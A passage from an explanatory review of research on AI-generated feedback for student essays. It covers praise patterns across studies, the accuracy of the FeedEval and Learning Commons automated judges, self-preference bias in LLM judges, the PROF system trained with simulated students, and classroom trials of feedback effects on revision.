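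The change in wording is also too small to notice in a single comment. If a comment has 15 countable words, each equally likely to be on the "Black" list, about 14% of comments written without the description would contain a word from the list, compared with about 36% of those written with it, so most comments would contain none either way. Tan and colleagues needed around 300 essays per description before their word lists stabilized.

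Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review AI feedback before students see it. That would catch mistakes, but a teacher who reviews one essay at a time has the same problem as the rater. Comparing the feedback across a class is better but still unreliable, because the students' essays differ.

A fairer test would pair each essay with several descriptions of the student, count the critiques and items of praise, and have raters compare the complete sets of feedback without knowing which description was used for each. Critiques of argument should be counted separately from grammar corrections, or the extra corrections for English learners could hide a lack of comments on their ideas.

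### Praise and the quality of the essay

Praise can legitimately vary because some essays are better than others. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and from Llama 2 to Llama 4, score 5,269 student essays and explain the scores. The researchers then used software to find positive and negative sentences in the explanations about qualities such as organization and language.

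Models generally gave more praise and less criticism to essays they scored higher. This consistency is reassuring but unsurprising, because the prompt asked them to justify their scores. The models' scores matched human scores poorly. The highest quadratic weighted kappa between any model and a human was 0.34, while pairs of human raters reached 0.72 on the two sets of essays that had two raters.

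The models usually scored weak essays higher than humans did and strong ones lower. If praise follows those scores, weak essays probably get too much of it and strong essays too little, although Mathew and colleagues didn't compare praise with human scores directly. Many of the overrated essays were short and readable, and the models often noted that these essays addressed the prompt. Addressing the prompt is a strength, but whether it deserves praise depends on the student.

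Better prompting may help. In Idowu and Almasoud's study, graded examples brought GPT-5.1's scores much closer to human ones, but nobody has tested whether such examples also make praise more accurate.

Praise also covered fewer qualities of writing than criticism did. In one set of essays, about 60% of GPT-4.1's praise was about ideas and about half of Llama 2's was about style. No more than 10% of any model's praise was about conventions such as spelling and punctuation, so a student who improved mainly in punctuation might never be praised for it.

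### Praise in every response

Agostini and Picasso's results look like the opposite of FEEDTYPE's. They had seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assess 35 lesson plans by groups of trainee teachers. Every model praised all 35 plans, but only 34–57% of the responses, depending on the model, recognized progress, such as clearer learning objectives than in the previous design.

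A model can easily reach 100% on this measure, because each response covered five criteria and one positive remark anywhere was enough to count. GPT-4o, itself one of the models under review, did the coding. The figure shows that praise was routine, but not how much praise there was or whether the plans deserved it. Recognizing progress is more informative to students, because it can't apply to everyone.

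Specific feedback can still contain unhelpful praise. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 short reflective essays by Estonian undergraduates, along with chatbot feedback and the students' opinions of it. Most students used ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of the feedback 4 or 5 out of 5 for how closely it referred to the essay, but students described only 57% of it as helpful. As the semester went on, students more often noticed problems, including generic advice and overly soft praise.

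The students may have grown tired of the assignment, as Karjus and colleagues acknowledge. But praise could also lose its effect when it is repeated. The tenth compliment on a student's honest reflection may be as accurate as the first, but by then she already knows that honesty is one of her strengths. A rater who sees only the tenth comment would have no reason to give it a lower score.

These essays also show why a model shouldn't praise effort it has no evidence of. An AI-text detector classified 28% of them as likely AI-generated and another 12% as mixed. The detector doesn't officially support Estonian, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, telling some of these students that their hard work had paid off would have meant praising them for text a chatbot wrote.

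### Too little praise and too much

The studies conflict less once their tasks are side by side.

| Study | What the model had to write | What counted as praise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almousa and colleagues | One constructive comment on a paragraph | A comment with no other purpose | Almost none |
| Tan and colleagues | Comments throughout an essay to help the student revise | No direct count; words that became more common with a description | More compliments with some descriptions, less discussion of evidence |
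| Agostini and Picasso | Scores, comments and suggestions on a whole project | One positive remark anywhere | In every response |
| Mathew and colleagues | A score and an explanation | Positive sentences about a quality of the essay | More when the model's score was higher |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | A reply to a user's statement | The strength of all praising sentences | Often more than was due |

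Two of these studies tested GPT-4o. It praised every lesson plan for Agostini and Picasso. In *Marked Pedagogies*, it was one of four models that gave feedback without a description of the student, and Tan called that feedback rather discouraging and focused on corrections, according to The Hechinger Report. The students and their work also differed, but a likely cause is that the first study asked for an evaluation, which invites remarks about what went well, whereas the second asked for help with revision, which invites a list of things to fix.

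"Excess" also means different things. In *Marked Pedagogies*, it means more praise than the same essay got when the student was described differently. A model could write praise in 5% of its comments to one group and 10% to another, when a good teacher would write it in 25% for both. The model would then be giving both groups too little praise and still treating them unequally. Asking for more praise would fix the shortage but might make the inequality worse.

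Writor uses a separate prompt to generate up to three items of praise per draft, which prevents the near absence of praise found in FEEDTYPE. But if the model always gives three, a draft with only one real strength will get two undeserved compliments.

Filtering comments after a model generates them could remove good praise. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* used three small models to judge whether comments were accurate and relevant, and their judgments often differed on legitimate praise, among other things. A tool that required all three to approve a comment could therefore remove praise while keeping corrections.

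Researchers could test a model on FEEDTYPE's paragraphs with a prompt that includes the student's previous draft and lets the model choose between praise, a critique and no comment. Coders would count praise inside critiques as well as on its own, and apply the four tests to each item. If a current model still wrote almost no praise on final drafts, the original prompt couldn't be the explanation.

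## Automated judges of feedback: FeedEval and the Learning Commons evaluators

The two people who coded Writor's output read 96 comments. A company that sends students thousands of comments a day can't check them that way, so some developers use a language model as the judge. One such judge, FeedEval, agreed with teachers on 82–86% of comparisons. Five evaluators from the education organization Learning Commons agreed with experts on 70–95% of their test items. Both results are weaker than they look, because about three-quarters of FeedEval's comparisons seem to have had the same right answer, and Learning Commons tested its evaluators on sentence completions instead of essays, with as few as 15 items per evaluator.

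### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge takes a comment, a criterion and usually the student's text, and returns a score. Some judges, such as Learning Commons' evaluators, score one comment at a time. FeedEval compares several comments on the same essay and picks the best. This doesn't require a fixed standard, but the chosen comment will still be bad if all the candidates are.

Developers can write the criterion into a prompt for a large model or train a smaller model on pairs of better and worse comments. Unlike UniMatch, neither kind of judge has an instructor's comment to compare with, so it must infer what a good comment would be.

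Developers check a judge by having people label comments that were not used to build it, then calculating the percentage to which the judge gives the same label. As with two human coders, this percentage can be misleading when most comments deserve the same label, so kappa is useful here too.

### What FeedEval rewards

For *FeedEval*, three researchers at KAIST in South Korea trained three models of about three billion parameters, one for each quality they wanted to judge.

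| Quality | Definition | Training data | Which feedback counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Refers explicitly to relevant parts of the essay | 41,000 examples labeled by GPT-4o | Feedback that quotes more of the essay, in more of its sentences |
| Helpfulness | Gives guidance the student can act on | 14,000 pairs from three sources | Mostly feedback that students used or that people ranked higher |
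| Validity | Diagnoses the essay's quality correctly by the rubric | 99,000 pairs made from GPT-4's output | Feedback that fits the rubric's description of the score |

The researchers used a formula to produce the specificity data. GPT-4o first found the parts of the essay that each piece of feedback quoted. The researchers then calculated the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay and the share of essay sentences that the feedback refers to, and combined the two as an F1 score.

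The ninth grader's paragraph about school start times has four sentences. Here are two invented pieces of feedback on it:

- "'He goes to bed at ten' answers the reader who thinks tired students just stay up too late."
- "You write that school 'should start at 9:00' and that your brother 'fell asleep on the bus.' You also write that 'teenagers need more sleep' and that 'everyone would get better grades.'"

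The first comment has one sentence, which quotes one of the student's four, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The second quotes all four and scores 1, although it only repeats the paragraph back to her. In a twenty-sentence essay, the first comment would score about 0.10. The formula makes more sense for FeedEval's own task, explaining an essay's score on a whole trait such as word choice, than for a comment on one sentence.

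Some of the helpfulness data came from English learners who revised with an LLM's feedback. The researchers ranked feedback that students used above feedback they didn't use, but a student may use a comment because it saves her effort. They also had GPT-5.1 rewrite 45 comments written by people and labeled every rewrite as better than the original. This teaches the judge to prefer AI writing, though 45 pairs out of 14,000 probably don't have much effect.

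The validity judge receives the feedback and the rubric's description of the human-assigned score, but not the essay, and estimates whether the feedback follows from that description. Suppose the ninth grader scored low on evidence. "You don't give any examples from your own life" could pass because it fits a low score, even though she wrote about her brother. The teachers' guidelines also cover how accurately the feedback uses the rubric's expressions, so copying the rubric's wording should help.

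Earlier rubrics included a criterion for whether feedback reveals the answer. FeedEval drops this criterion because an essay has no single correct answer. But a comment can still write the student's next sentence, and FeedEval does not penalize this.

### Agreement with three teachers

Three teachers with master's degrees in English education chose the better feedback in 150 pairs for each quality, all written by GPT-5.1. The table shows how often each judge made the same choice as the teachers. The last row is an estimate from the published accuracy, F1 and kappa.

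| | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedEval (a 3-billion-parameter Llama model) | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| FeedEval's kappa | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, best prompt | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
| Giving the same answer every time | about 75% | about 74% | about 72% |

FeedEval beat two much larger models, so training on examples of feedback clearly helped. But the same answer, such as "the first piece is better," must have been correct for about three-quarters of the pairs. A judge that always gave that answer would have beaten both large models on helpfulness and validity, and would have trailed FeedEval by only 7 to 12 points.

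The kappas allow for this and show moderate to substantial agreement. After two rounds of practice with the definitions, the teachers agreed with each other much more closely (above 0.85 on 30 pairs). FeedEval therefore doesn't yet match a trained teacher, even on its own criteria. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the table doesn't show how well a current model would judge with only a prompt.

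A slower version of the specificity judge, in which GPT-4o applied the formula directly, did better, agreeing with people 89.2% of the time (kappa = 0.72). The researchers used the small model because it was more efficient.

All the feedback in this test came from GPT-5.1, so the test can't show whether FeedEval would fairly compare a teacher's comment with a model's.

### Filtering feedback by its scores

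The researchers next tested whether FeedEval's choices were useful. GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each trait of each essay, and FeedEval picked the best and worst of each set. The essays came from a public collection of more than 10,000 by students in grades 8 and 10. The researchers then trained models to score essays and write feedback, some on the best feedback and others on the worst. The table shows how closely the models' scores agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. The Llama figures in the last two rows are averages of the published results for each trait.

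| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.528 | 0.689 |
| Scores and the worst feedback | 0.562 | 0.676 |
| Scores and the best feedback | 0.580 | 0.692 |

The feedback FeedEval chose as best led to slightly better scoring than the worst, by 0.018 for Llama and 0.016 for Qwen. When GPT-5.1 chose the feedback, the difference was only 0.003 for each model. For Qwen, though, even FeedEval's best feedback improved scoring by only 0.003 over no feedback, much less than the typical variation between training runs of about 0.02. Feedback helped both models more on a second collection of shorter answers, and FeedEval's choices again did better than GPT-5.1's.

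Comparing the best feedback with the worst also makes filtering look more valuable than it would be in practice, because a developer who doesn't filter gets average feedback, not the worst of eight. A comparison with a randomly chosen piece of feedback would have shown how much filtering adds.

The researchers had two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, revise essays as simulated students. (The feedback system PROF also relies on simulated revisions.) The essays' automatic scores rose more when the models received the feedback that FeedEval rated highest. Three education experts also preferred the essay revised with the better feedback in 70.3% of 300 pairs. For usefulness, they gave the best feedback an average of 4.67 out of 5 and the worst 1.30.

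FeedEval can find feedback that a small model uses well, but a student may misread a comment, disagree with it or lose interest. A model this small probably does best when a comment tells it exactly what to write. If so, this test favors the directive comments and copyable text that Writor tries to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that the method still needs testing with real students.

### The Learning Commons evaluators

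Learning Commons released five evaluators in June 2026 for developers to check AI-generated feedback before students see it. They follow a rubric by Quill.org, which makes online writing exercises, and Leanlab Education, an education research organization, with the feedback researcher Anastasiya Lipnevich. Each evaluator is a prompt for GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since superseded. It takes the student's response and the feedback, and returns a 1 or a 0 with an explanation.

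Leanlab labeled 39 to 82 examples for each evaluator. Learning Commons used some of these to improve the prompt automatically and kept the rest for testing. The counts and 95% Wilson intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Evaluator | What earns a 1 | Correct with the original prompt | Correct with the improved prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength Acknowledgement | Names a specific, accurate strength, or doesn't praise when nothing deserves it | 25 of 34 | 24 of 34 | 54–83% |
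| Actionability | Gives a concrete next step, or none if the student doesn't need one | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Student Response Anchor | Responds to the student's own idea and understands it | 18 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 60–91% |
| Appropriateness | Is right about whether the student needs to revise | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Manageability | Usually has at most four sentences and two issues | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 70–99% |

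Learning Commons warns that these samples are small and the results only "directional." With 20 items, the Appropriateness evaluator's accuracy on new feedback could be 85% or no better than a coin toss. For praise, the improved prompt did slightly worse than the original.

An evaluator can also be right on most items without distinguishing between them. With its original prompt, the Manageability evaluator was right on 67% of the test items, but its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for 1s and 0s) was only 40%, which together mean that it gave all 15 items the same answer.

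The results may also be slightly too high. Learning Commons chose GPT-5.4 because it had the best average accuracy across the five evaluators, about 82%. The five test results also average 82%, which suggests that Learning Commons used the same items to choose the model and to measure its accuracy. Some of GPT-5.4's lead may have been luck that won't carry over to new feedback.

The students in these tests had completed a sentence with "because" and a reason, rather than writing full essays. Learning Commons says it hasn't verified the evaluators on other prompts, genres or subjects. It also describes the test feedback as teachers' feedback, although the evaluators are mainly meant to check AI feedback, so the tests wouldn't show whether GPT-5.4 is too generous to AI writing.

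The difference in length matters most for Manageability. Writor can leave five critiques on one draft, which would exceed the limit of two issues if the evaluator assessed them together. Five critiques may be too many for a one-sentence answer but reasonable for a three-page essay.

Praise is also easy to imitate. In an example from Learning Commons' *Strength Acknowledgement* evaluator, a student argues that AI-powered pets are a good alternative to real ones "because they could help around the house etc." The feedback begins, "You're right, the AI pets could help around the house," and then asks for more details from an article. The evaluator gives this a 1 for naming a strength, although the sentence only agrees with the student and doesn't explain what is good about the reason. Learning Commons' *Student Response Anchor* gives the same sentence another 1 for referring to the student's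 work. A model could pass both tests by starting every comment with "You're right" and repeating what the student wrote.

### What "appropriate" means

In the Writor audit, a critique is appropriate if it identifies a real issue in the chosen sentence and stays on it. In Learning Commons' *Appropriateness*, feedback is appropriate if it is right about whether the student needs to revise at all. Suppose students read an article about school start times and have to support a claim with one fact from it. These responses and comments are invented:

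| Student's response | Comment | Writor | Learning Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "School should start later because students at one school in the article slept 34 minutes more after the change." | "'Students at one school in the article' is a long phrase. How could you shorten it?" | Pass | Fail |
| "School should start later because sleep is good." | "You wrote that school should start earlier. Can you fix that?" | Fail | Pass |

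In the first row, the phrase is a little long and the comment stays on that phrase, which is all Writor's coders would require. But the student has already done what the assignment required, so by Learning Commons' definition she should have been told to move on. In the second row, the comment rightly asks the student to revise, but it is based on a misreading of her sentence. The Student Response Anchor evaluator should catch the misreading, so a developer needs both tests.

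Learning Commons' version suits short exercises, which a student can complete. An essay almost always has something left to improve, so feedback could pass by always including a request for another revision. The test would be most useful on final drafts, where the teacher in FEEDTYPE mostly gave praise and the models kept producing requests for changes.

Learning Commons later renamed this evaluator Revision Accuracy, which is a much clearer name. In July 2026 it added *Tone Appropriateness*, where "appropriateness" has a third meaning. This evaluator covers whether feedback is respectful, is about the work instead of the student, and avoids inflated praise.

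### Rewarding a next step without rewarding the answer

FeedEval's helpfulness judge and the Actionability evaluator both reward a concrete next step. Learning Commons' other July evaluator, *Withholding Answers*, checks whether the feedback does the student's thinking for her. Feedback may give hints, ask questions or name the kind of evidence that is missing, but it fails if it supplies the evidence or rewrites the response. The table applies these definitions to four comments on the ninth grader's jump from sleep to grades. The judgments come from reading the definitions, not from running the evaluators.

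| Comment | Concrete next step? | Withholds the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Change your last sentence to: 'A later start would let students sleep longer and concentrate in class, which could raise their grades.'" | Yes | No |
| "Explain how more sleep leads to better grades." | Yes | Yes |
| "What would someone who doubts that sleep affects grades want to know before reaching your last sentence?" | Probably | Yes |
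| "Your argument could be stronger." | No | Yes |

The first and last comments each pass only one test, so a developer needs both tests. The instruction to explain how sleep leads to better grades passes both, though it is directive. Requiring feedback to withhold the answer is therefore less strict than requiring it to be non-directive, and probably more practical, because it allows explicit feedback about what is missing.

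It would also help with cases like Writor's Edith Wharton critique, which probably fails by Learning Commons' definition because it supplies the interpretation of Paris.

However, Learning Commons' *Introduction*, as of November 2026, lists Withholding Answers but no longer lists Actionability or Strength Acknowledgement. A developer using only the listed evaluators would have no direct test of whether students can act on the feedback or whether it names something they did well. Low accuracy can't explain both removals, since Actionability had the best test result of the five. The page for Withholding Answers gives no accuracy figures, so it isn't clear how often GPT-5.4 detects feedback that gives away the answer.

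### Checking whether a comment is true

A judge can check accuracy in at least three ways, and each misses some errors.

An automated judge can compare a feedback comment with a human score of the essay, as FeedEval's validity judge does. This detects glowing feedback on a weak essay, but not a false statement that fits the score.

An automated judge can catch an invented quotation by checking the comment against the essay's words, but a comment can quote correctly and still get the meaning wrong. For example, "'He goes to bed at ten' shows that your brother stays up too late" quotes the student's exact words but reverses her point. The Student Response Anchor evaluator is supposed to catch this kind of misreading, but it was wrong on five of its 24 test items.

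The third way is to use knowledge of the subject. Lu, Mahesh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*, had GPT-4o comment on essays from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each rubric item, the model found the relevant sentences, decided whether the essay met the requirement and wrote a comment. Five teaching assistants then reviewed the comments on essays they had already graded.

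GPT-4o often misjudged whether students had used "demand" and "quantity demanded" correctly. (Demand is how much people would buy at every possible price, and quantity demanded is how much they would buy at one particular price.) It also rejected correct answers that were worded differently, such as a demand curve that "shifts leftwards" instead of a decrease in demand. In other cases it was too lenient, such as when it accepted a correct mention of a binding minimum wage, although one assistant also wanted the student to explain how binding and non-binding differ.

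These are errors about the essays, but a judge of feedback needs the same knowledge. If GPT-4o wrongly tells a student that she has confused the two terms, a second copy of GPT-4o will probably approve the comment. Lu and colleagues recommend rubrics that explain the concept, list acceptable alternatives and say how deep the explanation should go. A developer could put the same information in a judge's prompt. Learning Commons' evaluators take only the student's response and the feedback as inputs, so they can't check whether a detail about AI pets is in the article.

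Highlighting helped the assistants find GPT-4o's mistakes, because each comment was attached to the sentences the model had relied on and they could see what it had misread. One assistant worried about overlooking sentences that weren't highlighted. This is a real weakness, because a highlight can't show what the model missed. Most of the assistants said they would read the essay and form their own opinions first.

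The assistants weren't always right either. One accepted "alternatives" in place of "substitutes" in one session but took off points for it in another. A second assistant realized, while reading the AI comments, how much they had been missing. The human labels used to test a judge can contain the same kinds of error.

### Judges that prefer AI feedback

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) summarizes the known biases of LLM judges, which favor longer outputs and the first option in a comparison, and may favor models from their own developer. Showing the judge each pair in both orders can reveal the order bias. The length bias is harder to deal with because people may share it, as the FOXGLOVE ratings suggest.

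Two studies have found that automated judges favor AI feedback. Jordan and colleagues tested o4-mini, the judge in their MAGIC experiments, by having two of their team compare 12 pairs of model and human feedback on five criteria. The two raters agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.578, but o4-mini agreed with their final choices at only 0.139. The team concluded that o4-mini preferred LLM feedback in a way that people didn't. Its rating of Gemma 3's feedback as more helpful than the human commentary 100% of the time is therefore very weak evidence of what a teacher would have chosen.

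Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with feedback on programming answers. Their LLM judge scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did and scored LLM feedback higher. The criteria on which it overrated LLM feedback included whether the feedback concealed the answer. A judge with this weakness would be a poor check on a tool that is supposed to avoid giving students text they can copy.

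A judge may score its own feedback highly because that feedback is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the judge's scores with an independent judgment of the same outputs, much as Chen and colleagues did with their human raters. Even if the judge's scores for its own feedback are higher than the independent ones, the cause could be the feedback's length or a general bias toward polished prose rather than a bias toward the judge's own work.

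Research outside education suggests that self-preference is common. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers more favorably than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The size of the bias depends on how researchers measure it. One model gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It may have scored all answers low, but its own less so.

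*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favored their own outputs even when scoring them against a detailed rubric. On one medical benchmark and one programming benchmark, the bias grew as the outputs got longer. Developers who generate feedback with an OpenAI model and check it with Learning Commons' GPT-5.4 evaluators should therefore test for this bias. Using a judge from another company would help, but it wouldn't remove a general preference for AI writing.

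### Correcting a judge with a sample read by hand

The usual remedy is for people to read a random sample of what the judge scored. *iRULER* (2026) is a good model, although its judge scored essays instead of feedback. The researchers randomly chose 96 of 192 essays for two English tutors to score. Both tutors scored the same 24 and they split the other 72, so the researchers could compare how closely the judge agreed with the tutors to how closely the tutors agreed with each other.

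It also matters which readers an automated judge agrees with. A judge that perfectly matched the teachers in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* would still have predicted poorly how the students responded.

A hand-read sample can also correct the judge's totals. Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's comments and 80% of some teachers' comments. People then reread random samples of the comments that passed and the comments that failed:

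| | Judge's pass rate | Passed comments that deserved to pass | Failed comments that deserved to pass | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 85% | 40% | 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 80.5% |
| Teachers | 80% | 95% | 50% | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86% |

The judge scored the model 10 points above the teachers, but the corrected figures put the teachers 5.5 points ahead. The judge had overrated the model's comments and underrated the teachers', so a single error rate for all the comments would have hidden this reversal. The sample therefore has to include enough comments from each source, and enough that failed as well as passed. The people reading the sample shouldn't know who wrote each comment or how the judge rated it.

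## Whether feedback changes the student's revision

Students who get feedback from a language model usually revise a little better than students who get none. There is much less evidence that they later write better without help. In a 2026 trial with 1,176 university students, those who went straight to GPT-5's feedback improved their drafts more than those who got comments from classmates, but they did no better on a later task without AI. Students who assessed their own drafts before reading GPT-5's feedback did better on both the revision and the later task.

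### What a pasted sentence changes

A comment can affect whether the student acts on it, whether her revised draft is better, whether she writes better later without help, and how motivated she is. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others.

Suppose two ninth graders hand in the same paragraph about school start times, which jumps from sleep to grades without explanation. One gets the directive critique, with a finished sentence about sleeping longer and concentrating in class, and pastes that sentence in. The other gets the question about what a doubter would want to know and adds, "If your awake in class you learn more." Both students acted on the comment, and both paragraphs now explain the jump. A grader would probably prefer the first paragraph because of the sentence the model wrote.

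The first student may have noticed that the sentence supplies a missing step, or she may have pasted it in without reading it. Her draft would look the same either way, so only her next essay could show whether she noticed.

Whether students act on a comment is also a poor measure of success by itself, since a student is right to ignore a wrong comment. More feedback doesn't always lead to more revision, as the title of *Generative AI offers more but students revise less* indicates. That experiment randomly assigned 70 graduate students to revise an argumentative essay with feedback from a teacher or from AI given one of two prompts.

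### PROF and its simulated students

*Closing the Loop* (Nair, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes PROF, a system that learns from how drafts change after feedback. The researchers chose this approach to try to avoid defining good feedback. Language models revised the drafts because training with real students would take far too long.

The data came from an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students wrote a persuasive letter about a higher minimum wage and automation, got comments from three classmates, and revised. The researchers had 363 such cases, and they trained PROF on 291 of them:

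1. They trained a student simulator, based on the small open model Llama 3 8B, to turn a first draft and its comments into a revised draft.
2. They trained another copy of Llama 3 8B to write comments like the classmates'.
3. The commenting model wrote several versions of its feedback on each letter, and the simulator revised the letter with each version.
4. GPT-4 scored the revisions with the course rubric. The feedback that led to the best revision and the feedback that led to the worst became a training pair.
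5. A method called direct preference optimization used these pairs to make the commenting model more likely to write the better kind of feedback. The researchers then repeated steps 3 to 5 twice.

They tested PROF on the other 72 letters with a different simulator, based on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the revisions and rated the feedback on four qualities, including whether it encourages active learning, meaning it guides students without telling them exactly what to change. All scores in the table are out of 100, and the PROF rows show the setting with the best revision results.

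| Who wrote the feedback | Simulated revisions | Encourages active learning | Average of four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with examples of classmates' comments | 77.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained only on classmates' comments | 79.4 | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| PROF after one round | 80.0 | 78.3 | 70.6 |
| PROF after three rounds | 79.4 | 79.2 | 72.4 |

PROF's best version scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-4 on revisions, but a model that only imitated classmates already scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-4. The nine versions of PROF tested averaged 78.9, slightly below the imitating model's score. So training on simulated revisions did little or nothing to improve the revisions, though it greatly improved GPT-4's ratings of the feedback.

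The imitator's feedback led to better revisions than GPT-4's but scored 12 points lower on encouraging active learning. Nair and colleagues suggest that its comments were easier to carry out because they were more explicit. Under a rubric that rewards active learning, GPT-4's feedback would have ranked higher even though it led to weaker drafts. That ranking isn't necessarily wrong, because the simulators couldn't show which feedback teaches more.

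The scores are also not very reliable. GPT-4's scores for real students' revisions had a mean squared error of 0.082 against the instructors' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root is 0.29, so a typical error was about 29 points out of 100. Averaging over 72 letters cancels some of the error, but a difference of one or two points still means little.

The simulators also didn't revise much like students. On ten letters, students made an average of 4.5 changes that the feedback had asked for, while the GPT-3.5 simulator made between 1.6 and 1.9. PROF adapted to its simulator, learning to offer many more solutions when the simulator was set to make few edits. It gave less praise as training went on, which makes sense if praise doesn't help a simulator revise, though a discouraged tenth grader might need it to return to the draft.

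A more realistic simulator would fix some of these problems, but it still couldn't show that anyone had learned to write. The simulator's parameters don't change when it revises a letter, so it brings nothing from that letter to the next one. *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026) adds that simulated revision gives no direct evidence of how a particular learner developed an essay.

### Trials against no feedback

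Two early classroom trials compared feedback from GPT-3.5 with no feedback. In one, *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), 459 tenth graders learning English wrote argumentative essays and revised them. One group revised with the model's feedback and the other with only a general instruction to revise.

According to the summary in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, feedback in the trial improved revision by *d* = 0.19, which would put the average student with feedback ahead of about 58% of those without it. Motivation for future writing tasks rose by 0.36 and positive emotions by 0.34. The largest difference, 1.19, was in how useful students found what they had been given. Students' opinion of the feedback was therefore a poor guide to how much it improved their writing. The students also wrote on a second topic, but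 the findings in the title of the trial's own paper concern revision, motivation and emotions.

Chan, Lo and Wong (2024), in *Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI*, ran a similar trial with first-year students in Hong Kong. Students had 30 minutes to argue for or against banning tablets and smartphones for children under five. They then had 25 minutes to prepare and revise, with either up to 500 words of feedback or none. Instructors marked both versions. Students with feedback gained 7.59 marks and the others 4.47, a difference of 3.11 marks (*p* = 0.004).

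The paper reports a sample of 918 students, 342 with feedback and 576 without. But the significance tests have 192 degrees of freedom, which for two groups means 194 students. The published averages also point to 97 students per group, since each is a whole number divided by 97. The results include no explanation of what happened to the other 724 students. The result is less precise than one from 918 students would be, and it could also be biased if the researchers didn't choose the 194 at random.

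With 97 students in each group, the difference in gains is about 0.43 standard deviations. This isn't directly comparable with Meyer and colleagues' 0.19, because gains usually vary less than essay scores do.

With feedback, students reported motivation 1.7 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the difference in positive emotion wasn't statistically significant. Students who reported more motivation also improved far more, with a correlation of 0.88. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may have helped only by giving students a reason to revise an ungraded essay. Revising may also have affected the motivation students reported, because they answered the questionnaire afterward, and those who had just made a lot of changes may have described themselves as motivated.

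A third group given generic advice, such as "check that each paragraph has an example," would have distinguished between these explanations. Without one, neither trial can show that accurate, specific comments work better than generic ones.

### Better drafts and the same quiz scores

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes a tougher test, because students in both groups got feedback from trained teaching assistants. The trial ran in early 2025 with 354 students and 11 assistants, in the same introductory economics course at Michigan that supplied PROF's data. Some assistants used a tool called FeedbackWriter for the first essay while the others worked without AI, and the two groups swapped for the second.

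GPT-4o checked each essay against each item of the course rubric, as in Lu and colleagues' study of economics essays, and suggested either praise or a question that hinted at what was missing. Assistants could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and students saw only what an assistant had approved.

Drafts improved by 23 percentage points with FeedbackWriter and 17 without it. The researchers estimated the effect at *d* = 0.50 after adjusting for first drafts and other differences. Without those adjustments, the effect is about 0.4 (the six-point difference divided by the improvements' standard deviation of 16 points). The final drafts differed by only two points, averaging 69% with FeedbackWriter and 67% without it, because the FeedbackWriter group had started slightly lower.

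In this study, feedback that scored better on a rubric was associated with better revision. An automated rater classified 93% of the AI-assisted critiques as promoting independent learning, compared with 82% of the others, and 89% as actionable, compared with 76%. But the AI-assisted feedback was much longer, at 286 words compared with 157, and covered more of the rubric. Students may have revised better simply because their assistants had pointed out more of what was missing.

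The scoring may also have favored FeedbackWriter. GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed a suggestion were revising to meet the standard used to score them. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgments, but we can't tell from that figure whether the remaining errors helped one group more than the other.

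To measure learning, the course offered an optional economics quiz the day after the final draft was due. The FeedbackWriter group averaged 59% and the other group 56%. That small gap seems to come from the mix of quizzes. The first quiz was much easier and made up about 51% of the FeedbackWriter group's quizzes but 41% of the other group's. After adjustment, the difference was −0.7 points (*p* = 0.31).

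That adjustment is flawed because it holds the quality of the final draft constant. If feedback helps students learn by improving their revisions, the adjustment removes the benefit the quiz was meant to detect. The published coefficients allow a rough correction. FeedbackWriter raised final drafts by 5 points, and each point corresponded to 0.09 points on the quiz, so the adjustment removed about half a point. Adding it back leaves a negligible difference of about −0.2 points.

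The students wrote better essays about economics but didn't do better on an economics quiz. The trial didn't include a later essay, so it can't show whether they became better writers.

### More revision without better work

These trials compared AI feedback with something else. Two other trials compared different kinds of AI feedback with each other, which tests more directly whether the qualities in a rubric matter.

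In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 329 students in a design and programming course at the University of Queensland to receive one of three kinds of feedback for a semester. Directive feedback told students what to fix. Metacognitive feedback, which is close to what writing centers call non-directive, prompted them to reflect. Hybrid feedback did both.

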